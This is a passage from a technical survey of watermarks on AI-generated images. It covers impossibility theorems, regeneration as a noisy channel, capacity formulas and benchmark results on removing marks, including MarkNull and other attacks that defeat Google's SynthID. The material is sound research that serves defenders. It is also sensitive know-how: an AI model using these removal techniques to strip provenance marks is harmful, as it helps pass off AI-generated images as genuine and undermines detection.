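An attacker who accepts any equally good picture can remove the watermark by generating a new one. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that this takes much weaker tools than the generator that made the marked image. They call a mark *strong* if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and *weak* if it resists only specified changes, such as those within some distance. The classical capacity results are about weak marks. Zhang and colleagues prove that strong marks are impossible under three premises.

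Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has a *judge* that rates from 0 to 1 how well any output responds to the prompt. They argue that checking a piece of work is no harder than producing it, so even the watermarked model could serve as the judge.

The attacker can also make small random changes, each with at least a fixed probability ε of not lowering the quality. Frequent failures are acceptable because the judge rejects any change that lowers the quality.

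Accepted changes form a random walk among outputs of at least the starting quality. Zhang and colleagues assume that the walk can get from any such output to any other, and that it doesn't fall into a repeating cycle. Under these assumptions, its position is almost independent of where it started after a number of steps called the *mixing time*.

The end point of the walk no longer depends on the secret key, so the detector flags it only about as often as it flags an unmarked output, which is the false-alarm rate α. Making false alarms rarer helps the attacker, because the walk is then less likely to end on a flagged output. In the simplified theorem, the attacker succeeds with probability of about (1 − α)/2. The factor of one half is there because the theorem assumes good mixing only from the median quality upwards. In the full version, the probability comes arbitrarily close to 1 − α. The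 number of changes the attacker has to try grows with the mixing time divided by ε.

Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help the attacker more than the designer. In a thought experiment, a user adds arbitrary conditions to a prompt until only one good answer remains. A model that followed the prompt perfectly could then give only that answer, leaving no room for a watermark. This is the limit from He and colleagues with N = 1.

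### Objections to the premises

In *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested the premises on watermarked text. To check mixing, they gave a language model a text from the walk and two possible starting texts, and asked which one it came from. If the walk had mixed after hundreds of changes, the model could only have guessed. The first model was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models answered the remaining 53 correctly. The walks were therefore still far from the independence from the starting text that the theorem requires.

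But a mark can disappear long before that. After sentence-by-sentence rewriting, 75% of texts marked with SIR, one of the three schemes tested, had detection scores in the normal range for unmarked text. Human reviewers checked 20 of these texts and judged quality intact in 13, which suggests that the rewriting removed the mark while preserving quality in about 49% of SIR texts. So even when mixing is too slow for the theorem to guarantee that an attack succeeds, the designer can't assume the watermark is safe.

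The judge also did poorly. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human comparisons of changed texts with their originals, and the best automatic judge reached an F1 score, a combined measure of missed and wrong verdicts, of 77%. Across all schemes and types of change, attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, and 10% after human review of quality. The study had only ten volunteer reviewers, and better models than the ones it used as judges now exist, so this is the objection most likely to weaken with time.

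Their remaining objection is that good outputs may form separate groups, with only worse outputs between them. A story like *Star Wars* and one like *The Lord of the Rings* can both be excellent, while the half-converted versions between them are muddled. Pictures could have the same problem. A street at noon might turn into the same street at night through dusk, but a portrait facing left would have to pass through odd-looking intermediate faces before it faced right. Larger changes could skip the bad versions, but they would be more likely to be rejected.

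Zhang and colleagues tested their argument on images only briefly, with two watermarks, neither of them seed-based. The average p-value rose from 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature, and from 0.00002 to 0.21 for an older watermark that ships with Stable Diffusion. The CLIP score for the older watermark barely moved, from 35.64 to 35.51. Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary because the model that altered the images was not much weaker than the watermarked models. Backgrounds and the shapes of objects also changed, which their definition of quality permits.

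The theorem shows that no mark can be secure against someone who will accept any equally good picture of a flooded street, provided the walk mixes in a feasible time. Nobody has measured that time for pictures, and such a person may instead use a generator that adds no mark. The theorem leaves open whether a mark can last as long as the picture remains recognisably the same one. Zhang and colleagues accept that removal may be preventable if the attacker has to stay within some distance of the original. The classical results and the impossibility proof are therefore compatible, because they set different limits on how the attacker may change the image.

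### Evidence in the picture itself

If a picture's layout identified its source, an attacker who kept the layout would also keep the evidence. Lee and colleagues base a test of authorship on this idea. An author registers a public identifier, and a cryptographic function computes the seed for each picture from that identifier, the prompt, the generator's settings and some random bits. The method uses no secret, and the author may publish all the inputs.

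To claim a picture found online, the author submits these inputs and a transformation that aligns the picture with the original. An adjudicator regenerates the original and compares the two in the generator's compressed representation, which small changes affect less than they affect pixels. The adjudicator then estimates the probability that a randomly generated picture would be at least as similar. Confirming a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ by counting would take about 10¹⁵ pictures, so Lee and colleagues assume that the tail of the distribution of similarity scores is of a known type and estimate its shape from a much smaller sample.

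With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, the probability that a guessed seed matches a picture could be kept to at most 2⁻⁵⁰ after compression, added noise, geometric changes and regeneration. A forger cannot work backwards from a picture to a suitable seed, because the cryptographic function's output is unpredictable, and so can only guess. A billion guesses would have about a one-in-a-million chance of success. Both claims depend on assumptions, one about the function and one about the tail of the probability distribution, and the assumption about the tail has mainly empirical support.

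So evidence in the content can survive regeneration that keeps the layout. It disappears when the picture resembles the original no more than another picture from the same prompt would, which is also the point at which Jeon and colleagues' capacity reaches zero. Like the 1997 spread-spectrum detector, the method requires knowing which original to compare. It can settle a dispute over one picture, but a platform couldn't use it to find out whether an AI made an unfamiliar file, because the platform would have no inputs to check.

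## Regeneration as a noisy channel

Regeneration adds noise to an image and then removes it, so the classical tools for noisy channels apply. Watermark evidence in the image's layout can survive this process, but a post-hoc mark of about 2 grey levels per pixel is too weak to change the layout, so it has to sit in details that a generative model can redraw.

### What the model keeps and what it replaces

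Regeneration with a diffusion model first adds random noise to an image or to a compressed representation of it, then runs the denoising process to produce a clean image. The denoiser has only the noisy version and what it learned in training about how images usually look. Structures much stronger than the noise, such as the outline of a tree, still determine the result. Where the noise is stronger than the image, the denoiser replaces the original detail with plausible new detail.

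According to *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025), the standard process corrupts fine detail (high frequencies) in fewer steps than coarse structure (low frequencies), and denoising then produces the coarse structure first and the detail to fit it. For photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the model in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) needed about 3.75 bits per colour value for an exact description. More than half of those bits described differences of about one grey level, which nobody can see. A 42 dB watermark changes each value by about two levels, so it is close to the part of the picture that a generative model can replace most freely.

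In *Lossy Compression with Gaussian Diffusion* (2022), Theis, Hoffman and colleagues built a compressor on the same principle, in which the sender transmits noisy pixels and the receiver denoises them. On 64×64-pixel images, it outperformed the best generative compressor of the time. Regeneration is therefore a form of lossy compression in which the decoder generates the detail the channel lost. More noise makes the result look more natural but less like the input, as *SDEdit* (2021) showed for image editing. With enough noise, the output is a random realistic picture.

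Costa's formula counts all of the attacker's noise as distortion, because the noise stays in the picture. If the attacker then runs a denoiser, only the damage that remains counts. In the running example, plain noise had to reach about 165 levels per pixel to hide half the marks, which left hardly any of the picture visible. A denoiser can turn an image that noisy back into a convincing photograph, though perhaps not of the same scene.

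### The theorem of Zhao and colleagues

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved that the noise added during regeneration limits every possible detector. Their attacker has only the watermarked image, doesn't know the scheme or the key, and cannot query the detector.

Let x be the host image, x_w the watermarked image, and φ the function that maps an image to the representation where the attack adds noise. φ may be the identity or a neural encoder. Let Δ be the maximum distance the watermark can move the representation, so that ‖φ(x_w) − φ(x)‖ ≤ Δ. The attack adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every component of φ(x_w).

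To find the best any detector could do, suppose that it knows the host, the marked image and the key. It receives a noisy point y and has to decide whether y started at φ(x) or at φ(x_w). Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, only the position of y along the line joining the two points carries any information. The optimal test is therefore to compute

T = (y − φ(x)) · (φ(x_w) − φ(x))

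and compare it with a threshold. This is the correlation detector of spread spectrum with the original subtracted, applied to the representation instead of the pixels, so its d′ is the distance between the two points divided by σ, which is at most Δ/σ. For a false-alarm probability α, the share of marks found is then at most

Φ(Δ/σ − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

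Denoising cannot raise this limit. The denoiser's output depends only on y and on random numbers independent of the mark. Running a detector on that output is therefore a test of y, and no test of y beats the optimal one. The same holds for anything done to the picture later, such as sharpening it before detection.

The argument comes from the mathematics of privacy, where the question is whether a noisy statistic reveals that one person's record was in a database. Zhao and colleagues took the curve relating the two kinds of error from Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) describes that curve as the tightest possible account of what Gaussian noise hides. (The proof by Zhao and colleagues prints σ² in places where it should have σ. The theorem itself is correct.)

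The table gives the limits for several values of Δ/σ. The last column is the smallest sum of the two error rates that any threshold can achieve.

| Δ/σ | Most marks found, 1% false alarms | Most marks found, 0.1% false alarms | Least total of misses and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 1 | 9% | 1.8% | 62% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% | 32% |
| 4 | 95% | 82% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.3% |

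Zhao and colleagues tested the theorem on 500 photographs that carried a classical frequency-domain watermark, using noise that put the ratio at about 0.86. At that ratio, no detector with a 1% false alarm rate can find more than about 7% of the watermarks. The watermark's own detector performed below the theorem's limit at every threshold.

They also proved that the presence of a mark does not by itself make the attack spoil the picture. If a denoiser restores the noisy host to within some distance of the original, it restores the noisy marked image to within the same distance, with a somewhat higher chance of failure. At a ratio of 1, a failure rate of one in 10,000 on the host becomes at most about one in 300 on the marked image. The reason is the same as for detection. If no test can tell the two outputs apart, a test of their quality can't either. The proof does not cover how well the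 denoiser restores the host itself, which gets harder as the noise increases.

### How much noise that takes

In the running example, the mark has a length of about 1,037. Reducing the ratio to 1 by adding noise directly to the pixels takes noise of about 1,037 grey levels on every pixel, about twenty times the variation in the picture. The theorem still holds, but this is not a practical way to remove the mark because no denoiser could recover the scene.

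Regeneration becomes a threat when the representation shrinks the mark more than it shrinks the picture. Zhao and colleagues measure this shrinkage by a factor L, the distance between the representations of the marked and unmarked images divided by the distance between the images themselves. Suppose, as before, that the layout accounts for 2,000 of the picture's variance of 2,500 and sits in 1% of the frequency coefficients. Each of those coefficients then has a typical size of about 447. A mark spread evenly over all the coefficients has only 1% of its energy there, so its length in the representation is 104 and L is 0.1. Noise of 104 per coefficient brings the ratio of the mark's length to the noise down to 1, but is less than a quarter of the layout's typical coefficient size. The model therefore keeps the scene and redraws the leaves, and no detector can reliably find the mark.

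A mark of the same energy placed entirely in that 1% keeps its full length. To defeat it, the noise would have to reach 1,037 per coefficient, more than twice the strength of the layout, which would also destroy the scene. Cox and colleagues long ago advised putting the mark in the parts of the image that matter most to a viewer, and regeneration is a stronger reason to do so than compression was.

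Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker who keeps only a few frequencies can bound L in advance for every mark. That can't be right in general, because a mark placed wholly in the kept frequencies is not shrunk. They accept that no useful bound may exist for neural encoders. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can greatly change such an encoder's output, so a designer who aligned the mark with one of those changes could make L much larger than 1. But this would not help against an attacker who used a different representation.

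The theorem also concerns one image at a time. When several noisy observations each carry a shift, their shift-to-noise ratios combine as the square root of the sum of squares, a rule that *Enhancing Differentially Private Mechanisms via Empirical Bayes* (2026) gives for privacy. At a ratio of 0.5, an ideal detector finds 0.5% of marks with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. If it can examine 100 regenerated images together, knowing that either all or none of them carried the mark, the combined ratio is 5 and it detects the mark about 97% of the time at the same false-alarm rate. A provider checking many images from a suspect account can therefore detect a watermark much more reliably than a reader with one file.

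### Missed marks against false alarms

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved a related limit for whole populations of images. They compare all unmarked images with all images marked under a given key. W is the average distance by which somebody would have to move the images of one population to turn it into the other, with the best possible pairing. After noise of strength σ and any denoising,

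missed marks + false alarms ≥ 2 Φ(−W/2σ).

The paper's right-hand side uses the error function, which gives the same number. Replacing Δ/σ with W/σ gives the last column of the table. The proof compares two overlapping bell curves. The detector's advantage is the part that doesn't overlap, and it grows more and more slowly as the curves move apart, so an average distance is enough to bound it.

A limit on the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates is weakest at the low false-alarm rates where public detectors operate. At a ratio of 2, it means that a detector with 0.1% false alarms must miss at least 32% of marks, whereas the curve of Zhao and colleagues raises that minimum to 86%. By the same curve and at the same ratio, a detector that finds half the marks has a false-alarm rate of at least 2.3%, or about 23,000 false reports per million unmarked images.

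Saberi and colleagues call the two errors "evasion" and "spoofing". In the theorem, spoofing means only that the detector flags an unmarked picture. The formula puts no limit on deliberate forgery, in which someone makes a genuine photograph look marked to discredit it or its supposed source. The two are connected through the threshold, because a detector that accepts faint, damaged marks also accepts faint, forged ones. In separate experiments, Saberi and colleagues transferred marks onto real photographs, and detection became less reliable for every scheme they tried, though RivaGAN held up best.

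Their removal experiments roughly follow the order that the theory predicts. Converted to PSNR, the distortion from the marks they class as subtle is roughly 36 to 40 dB. After medium-strength regeneration, detection scores for these marks were between 0.54 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. StegaStamp, which changes the image more, at about 28 dB, still scored 0.97. Blurring or compressing the regenerated images before detection rarely helped much, as expected if regeneration had removed the information.

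But the theorem does not explain all of that loss. The distances Saberi and colleagues list and the noise they used give a ratio of about 6 or more for the subtle marks. At that ratio, an ideal detector makes almost no mistakes. The listed distances are only upper limits on W, so the true ratio may be lower, perhaps much lower. Still, most of these marks probably failed because their detectors were never trained to read regenerated images. If so, better design could recover part of the loss, and the unavoidable part begins at stronger regeneration than the experiments suggest.

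### Marks that escape

The theorem of Zhao and colleagues applies to any watermark that changes the host image only slightly in squared error. That includes practically every post-hoc watermark with a high PSNR, if the attacker can find a representation that shrinks the change enough. A watermark can fall outside the theorem by changing the image more, as StegaStamp does, but the resulting blur is visible.

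Some regeneration uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the picture, with a noise level that depends on the picture. The proof also doesn't apply to this kind of regeneration as it stands, because the amount of noise could reveal the watermark. For example, if the encoder added noise to the host image but none to the marked one, a detector could easily tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues still found this kind of regeneration effective.

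Seed-based marks survive regeneration in a different way. Tree-Ring determines part of the image's layout, so a marked picture is very different from the one the same prompt would have produced without the mark. Saberi and colleagues measured a distance equivalent to about 11.5 dB, as expected for two separate pictures of the same subject. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the detector still found at least 99% of Tree-Ring marks after every form of regeneration they tried. They describe such a mark as somewhat "visible", but someone could notice the difference only by comparing the picture with the unmarked original, which viewers never see.

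If the distance between paired pictures is large, the proof doesn't guarantee removal based on that pair, but the mark may still be removable. Tree-Ring fixes only a small circle of frequencies in the starting noise, so there may be an unmarked picture much closer to the marked one than its pair. W would then be smaller than the listed distance, and the theorem could still guarantee removal. *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* (2025) found in experiments that detection of several seed-based marks got steadily worse as regeneration became stronger, though its own design lost the least.

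### A generator that the designer cannot change

For seed-based marks, Jeon and colleagues treat the generator itself as the channel. The designer chooses the starting noise but has to accept whatever the generator makes of it. In their simplest model, one sample of the picture is

X = aS + U + Z.

Here S is the context, such as the prompt, which the embedder knows and the detector doesn't. U is the part of the starting noise that shows in the output, and Z is randomness that the generator adds. All three are independent and normally distributed. The marked output must have exactly the same distribution as unmarked output for every message and context.

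The exact match is what makes a secret key necessary. For a given message, the embedder has to vary its choices so that the output looks ordinary to anyone without the key, and the key is where that variation comes from. Write P for the variance of U, T for the total variance of U and Z together, and K for the number of key bits per sample. The key lets the detector pin U down to within a fraction 2^(−2K) of its variance, and the rest acts as additional noise. The capacity in bits per sample is

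C = ½ log₂( T / (T − P(1 − 2^(−2K))) ).

The context does not appear in the formula because the embedder adapts to it, as Costa's writer adapts to the spots on the paper. Giving the detector the prompt would not raise the capacity.

In the example that Jeon and colleagues plot, Z has variance 1, U has variance 4 and the key supplies 2 bits per sample. T is then 5 and the fraction 2^(−4) is 1/16, so the detector can use 3.75 of the 4 units of variance in U. The capacity is ½ log₂(5/1.25), or 1 bit per sample. An unlimited key would raise it only to the earlier limit of 1.16 bits.

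### What one pass costs

Now an attacker runs the released sample through the same generator again. The attacker may know the context but not the message or the key. As before, the new output must follow the ordinary distribution.

The generator adds fresh noise of variance 1 on every run. The total variance has to stay at 5, so the input can have a variance of at most 4, and the attacker has to shrink the old sample before feeding it back in. With the context subtracted, the new sample is β times the old one plus independent noise, where β² is at most P/T, or 0.8. Even the gentlest genuine pass therefore removes a fifth of the mark's energy. That pass causes a mean squared change of about 1.06, compared with 10 for a fresh picture that shares only the context with the old one.

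An attacker who accepts more change can use a smaller β. Jeon and colleagues prove that a single code and detector can withstand every permitted one-pass attack up to a given distortion, and that this shrink-and-add-noise attack is the most damaging of these. In the example, an attacker whose distortion is halfway between that of the gentlest pass and that of a fresh picture leaves a capacity of about 0.12 bits per sample.

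### Repeated passes

If the attacker repeats the same kind of pass L times, the surviving share of the mark's energy is multiplied by β² each time, and the capacity becomes

C_L = ½ log₂( T / (T − β^(2L) P(1 − 2^(−2K))) ).

With the numbers above and the gentlest pass, this simplifies to ½ log₂(5/(5 − 3.75 × 0.8^L)). The table's last column compares the change since the first version with the change a fresh picture would bring.

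| Passes | Mark energy left | Capacity (bits per sample) | Change since the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 0.66 | 11% |
| 2 | 64% | 0.47 | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.20 | 43% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.06 | 67% |

The payload a mark can carry shrinks quickly at first and then by about a fifth per pass, without ever reaching zero, so smaller payloads last longer. A payload of half a bit per sample survives one pass, a tenth of a bit survives seven, and a hundredth survives seventeen. If a picture consisted of 16,384 independent samples, the number of starting values in Gaussian Shading, a 256-bit message would in principle survive fifteen passes. Its key would have to be 32,768 bits long, because the model requires a match that holds against observers with unlimited computing power.

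In this model, ten gentle passes have the same effect as one rougher pass that changes the picture by the same total amount, because both leave the same correlation with the first version. By the tenth pass, the squared error between the sample and the first version is two thirds of what it would be for an unrelated sample. The mark and the resemblance to the first picture both fade, but at different speeds. A viewer who compares each version only with the one before it would miss the drift.

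### Where the model stops

These capacities hold for a scalar Gaussian channel with independent samples and squared error. Real generators are neither linear nor Gaussian, and running them backwards to read the mark adds errors. The loss in the gentlest pass comes entirely from Z, so a generator that added no randomness could return the same picture without weakening the mark.

The formula assumes that the attacker uses the designer's generator. Jeon and colleagues show that, for one pass in the scalar model, this assumption doesn't affect the result, since the same capacity holds against any attack that treats samples separately and preserves the output distribution. A real attacker doesn't have to preserve that distribution. The image only has to look fine, even if its statistics would be detectable in a large collection, so the true worst case may be more damaging to the watermark.

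For repeated passes, the formula gives the exact capacity when every pass shrinks the sample and adds Gaussian noise as described, but nobody has shown that this is the most damaging sequence. A sequence that adapts each pass to the earlier ones might destroy the payload sooner.

Jeon and colleagues extend the capacity without attacks to many directions, which the generator expresses with different strengths. With a short key, the best design uses it on the strong directions first. If the scalar result held for each direction separately, the same choice would also be better under regeneration. A direction in which the starting noise has seven times the variance of the generator's own noise would keep 88% of its mark energy in a gentle pass, while one with half the variance would keep only 33%.

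## Measured survival under regeneration and AI editing

The theorems on regeneration lead to four predictions about real images. A weak post-hoc mark should fade as regeneration gets stronger. A mark should last longer if it changes the image more, or if it puts the same amount of change into low frequencies. A mark that fixes part of the layout should outlast one that sits in the pixels. Each extra pass should remove a share of what remains. Tests since 2024 mostly support these predictions, but they can't separate the effect of using low frequencies from other differences between watermarks.

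### From three watermarks to 32

The 2024 benchmark WAVES tested three watermarks against 20 kinds of attack. Later that year, researchers competed to remove watermarks from images in the NeurIPS contest "Erasing the Invisible". The winning team reported that a small shift of the whole picture can defeat Tree-Ring, even though its rings withstand rotation. This is probably because a shift changes the phase of every Fourier value, and Tree-Ring's detector compares phases as well as strengths.

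*WARP* tests 32 watermarks against 34 attacks, including the contest's shift. Twenty-six of the watermarks are post-hoc, ranging from classical frequency methods from 2007 to neural methods from 2025. The other six work inside the generator: Stable Signature and five seed-based watermarks, including Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. The attacks include traditional distortions such as compression and rotation, regeneration (with two AI editors), "purification" networks, which researchers built to remove adversarial changes from images, and methods designed or tested specifically for erasing watermarks.

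The team started from 1,000 photographs and 1,000 AI-generated pictures and processed more than 2.8 million images. It set the false-alarm probability at 0.01%, a tenth of the rate in Google's tests. To find the threshold, it treated the bits read from unmarked pictures as fair coin flips, a shortcut that Gowal and colleagues avoid. A check with 100,000 unmarked photographs and one watermark, TrustMark, gave nearly the same detection rates.

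### Post-hoc marks under regeneration

Regeneration damaged the watermarks more than any other family of attacks. The table shows the average share of bits misread across 24 post-hoc watermarks, for the smallest and largest images in the benchmark.

| Attack | 299 × 299 pixels | 2040 × 1300 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 50 | 20% | 7% |
| Purification | 17% | 9% |
| Regeneration | 37% | 31% |

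Watermarks survive compression better in large images because most detectors first shrink the image to between 224 and 512 pixels, which averages out fine damage. This averaging helps little against regeneration, because the generative model has replaced the content at its own working resolution. If every bit had a 37% chance of error, a 256-bit watermark could carry only about 12 bits of message, even with ideal error correction.

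These averages combine marks that survive with marks that are read no better than chance. Regeneration with a large generator from 2024 pushed most post-hoc marks towards 50% errors, regardless of their design. The regenerated images scored at or near the top on quality measures that don't use the original, but LPIPS, which compares each image with its original, showed a large change. The attack therefore replaced one good image with another, as the theory describes, and a viewer who had never seen the original would have no reason to suspect the change.

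### Payload and robustness

*WARP* also plots payload against visibility. In older marks such as HiDDeN, a larger payload brings visible damage. Pixel Seal, Chunky Seal and InvisMark carry more bits at equal or better quality, and *WARP* concludes that robustness is increasingly the main limit. This fits the classical formulas, which put the maximum payload of an unedited image at hundreds of thousands of bits. Better embedders therefore have a lot of room to improve payload and quality together. Strong regeneration lowers the maximum for a post-hoc mark so far that little of that room remains.

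A longer payload can even make a mark easier to detect. The team compares marks of different lengths by counting how many bits match a known message. At a false-alarm probability of 0.01%, a 30-bit mark needs 26 matches, so it tolerates 4 errors, while a 256-bit mark needs 159 matches and tolerates 97 errors. The long message works like a spread-spectrum pattern because the detector combines 256 weak pieces of evidence into one yes-or-no answer.

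A short message makes a watermark harder to detect when few false alarms are allowed. HiDDeN embeds 30 bits, and its detection rate, averaged over all attacks, fell from 82% to 1% when the false-alarm probability was lowered from 10% to one in a hundred million. But Chunky Seal, with 1,024 bits, did no better than Pixel Seal, with 256, because each of its bits is weaker. A longer message also loses part of its advantage when the detector doesn't know the message in advance and has to search a million users' identifiers.

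### Strength, training and frequency

StegaStamp changed images more than any other post-hoc watermark in the benchmark and was also the most robust of them overall. Across all attacks and five image collections, StegaStamp and Robust-Wide had bit error rates between 8% and 11%, compared with about 27% and 34% for two classical watermarks. Robust-Wide is much less visible than StegaStamp, but it was trained with an instruction-driven image editor in the loop. Comparing finished systems therefore can't separate the effect of a watermark's strength from the effect of its training.

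Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, ran a cleaner test by varying strength within a single design. They raised the embedding strength step by step for Tree-Ring and for HSTR, a seed-based mark they had designed earlier, and ran three AI editors on the marked pictures. They computed d′ from the scores each detector gave to marked and unmarked pictures. The d′ after editing rose at every step for all six combinations of watermark and editor. On its own, d′ before editing accounted for 96% of the variation in d′ afterwards. Stronger marks also reduced fidelity to the source picture, consistent with the classical trade-off.

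The evidence on frequency is mixed. Regeneration redraws fine detail first, so a mark there should be lost first. Yet StegaStamp leaves a ring-shaped trace in the middle and high frequencies. *SpecGuard* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2025) deliberately puts its message in the highest-frequency band and reports that it withstands regeneration. Neither case contradicts the theorem, which lets a mark in fine detail survive if it is strong enough or the regeneration adds little noise. The prediction about frequency applies only to marks of equal energy, and these systems differ in energy and training as well as frequency.

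### Marks in the layout

In the *WARP* results, two seed-based marks, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, kept much more of their robustness under regeneration than post-hoc marks did. The six marks made inside the generator also caused almost no loss of image quality. FID was slightly better with the mark than without it for five of them, and worse by 0.14 for MaXsive. Differences this small are probably due to chance.

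In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) report how well individual watermarks survive regeneration by an autoencoder, by a diffusion model and by controllable regeneration, a 2025 method that can start from much noisier versions of the picture and uses the original's content and layout to guide the rebuilding. They marked 100 pictures with each scheme. The table gives the percentage of message bits read correctly (guessing would get 50%). For Tree-Ring, which has no message, it gives the percentage of pictures detected at a false-alarm probability of 1%.

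| Watermark | Autoencoder | Diffusion | Controllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN (post-hoc) | 65 | 62 | 58 |
| HiDDeN (post-hoc) | 61 | 62 | 60 |
| Stable Signature (retrained generator) | 63 | 49 | 48 |
| VINE (trained for AI edits) | 97 | 92 | 69 |
| Gaussian Shading (seed-based) | 99 | 100 | 92 |
| PRC (seed-based) | 84 | 97 | 52 |
| Tree-Ring (seed-based) | 83 | 78 | 31 |

The two post-hoc marks were close to chance after even the mildest treatment, while Gaussian Shading kept 92% of its bits after the harshest. But marks placed in an image's layout don't always survive. PRC, the scheme by Gunn and colleagues whose code looks random, fell to chance under controllable regeneration, and Tree-Ring lost more than two thirds of its detections. Gaussian Shading stores 64 copies of each bit, which probably explains much of the difference. The Tree-Ring figures are well below the 99% or more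 that Zhao and colleagues measured.

UnMarker, also from 2025, alters pixels directly instead of regenerating the image, and its designers presented it as a universal remover. Cao and colleagues could still read 92% of bits on average across eight schemes after the attack, and 91% for PRC. Yet Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, found that UnMarker defeated the PRC detector on all 186 marked pictures they tested. The two teams used different pictures and measures of success, but those differences hardly explain such a wide gap. Their implementations and settings probably differed too, so a removal rate from a single laboratory deserves caution.

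Some removal methods target the layout itself by estimating the starting noise behind a picture and weakening the link between the two. Cao and colleagues' method, MarkNull, lowered average accuracy across the eight schemes to 53%, which they describe as close to guessing. Accuracy for Gaussian Shading fell to 42%, and to 32% under an earlier method of this type. Getting only 32% of 256 bits right is about six standard deviations below chance, so the message is still there with most of its bits reversed. A detector that also looked for the reversed message could flag such a picture, but it would raise a few more false alarms.

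### Google's SynthID

Cao and colleagues also tested SynthID-Image. They generated 20 pictures with Imagen 3, one of Google's image generators, tried nine removal methods on each, and asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether the results carried the mark. Autoencoder regeneration did not remove the mark from any of the pictures. The other eight methods, including diffusion regeneration, controllable regeneration and UnMarker, removed it from all 20.

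With so few pictures, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%. Gemini also gives a verdict without a score, so the test can't show whether the mark was gone or had only dropped below the threshold. A better detector might recover a weakened mark, and Gowal and colleagues point out that Google can update its detector at any time, whereas the marks in published pictures stay as they are.

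The result fits Google's claims more closely than it first appears. Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID robust to weak, off-the-shelf regeneration, and their example is autoencoders, the one method that failed to remove the mark. In their tests of SynthID-O, 98% of marks stayed readable even after combinations of everyday edits at their harshest. A fast version of MarkNull also defeated SynthID on all 20 pictures, taking half a second per picture on one data-centre processor, so Google's aim of keeping outsiders from removing marks at scale looks hard to meet.

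A gentler version of MarkNull also defeated SynthID every time, with a PSNR of 25.4 dB, a typical change of about 14 grey levels. At that distortion, the classical formulas allow the 42 dB mark in the running example a payload of roughly 4,000 bits, or about 400 if only a tenth of the coefficients can hold a mark. SynthID-O carries 136 bits, so the squared-error trade-off doesn't explain the loss. Either the attack concentrated its changes where they damaged this mark, or the detector had not learned to decode images altered this way.

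### When the user only wants a new background

Most people who run a marked picture through an AI editor have no interest in the mark. Lee and Cho tested this case with eight watermarks that a detector reads by estimating the starting noise. Five editors changed the pictures according to a text prompt, for instance by swapping an object, the style or the background. The edits were not aimed at removing the mark, and the detector received only the edited picture. The table gives the range of detection rates across the editors at their main settings. The last column is the average over seven further distortions, each applied separately after the edit.

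| Watermark | After the edit | After the edit and a further distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark, Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99–100% |

At these settings, ordinary editing hardly affected detection of any watermark except Tree-Ring. HSTR and HSQR are Lee and Cho's own designs, but three watermarks by other teams did at least as well as HSQR.

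The test's seven distortions cover brightness, contrast, compression, blur, denoising and two kinds of learned re-encoding, but not crops or rotations, which are a known weakness of watermarks that tie bits to positions. The detectors were set for a false-alarm probability of 1%, but five of them had actual rates between 1.7% and 3.4%. Recalibration changed the overall detection rates by at most about four percentage points. Lee and Cho measured false alarms only on unmarked pictures that no AI had edited, so the false-alarm rate for unmarked pictures after an AI edit remains unknown.

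The amount an image changes is a poor guide to whether its watermark survives. The AI editors changed images by an average LPIPS of 0.19 to 0.28, and PRC survived at least 99% of the time. In tests by Goonatilake and Ateniese, a removal attack called controllable regeneration changed images by a median LPIPS of 0.12 and defeated the PRC detector on 334 of 500. An edit can turn a dog into a tiger and still preserve the broad patterns that carry the watermark, whereas regeneration can destroy those patterns even when the new image looks almost identical to the original.

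Repeated edits weaken watermarks further. Lee and Cho edited pictures five times in a row with one editor. Detection of Tree-Ring fell from 98% to 6%. Detection of five other marks stayed at 100%, even though d′ kept falling for four of them. The first edit alone left 56% to 70% of the original d′ in the six marks for which they could measure it well. In the Gaussian model of Jeon and colleagues, a loss that large would take three to five of the gentlest possible passes. Every mark in that model loses the same fraction of d′ on each pass, but in Lee and Cho's later edits, marks with a higher d′ generally kept a larger fraction. Strength therefore seems to help more under repeated editing than the model predicts.

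The evidence for post-hoc marks is thinner. Robust-Wide shows that training on instruction edits can greatly help marks survive. According to Lee and Cho, *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) instead trains the editor to leave existing marks readable, which works only if the company running the editor agrees. Google's Nano Banana adds SynthID to the pictures it edits, according to *Seeing the Edit* (2026), so detecting SynthID afterwards doesn't show that an earlier SynthID mark survived.

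### The traces that removal leaves

A forensic program may still be able to tell that a picture has had its watermark removed. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a separate neural network for each of six removal methods to distinguish that method's outputs from ordinary pictures. At a false-alarm probability of about 1%, every network caught at least 99% of the outputs. A single network trained on all six methods caught 98%. Even diffusion regeneration that almost never removed the watermark was detectable.

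They then measured how often a removal succeeds completely, meaning that the detector misses the mark, the picture stays within an LPIPS of 0.35 of the marked version, and the forensic network does not flag the picture. They tested five of the methods on 150 marked pictures each.

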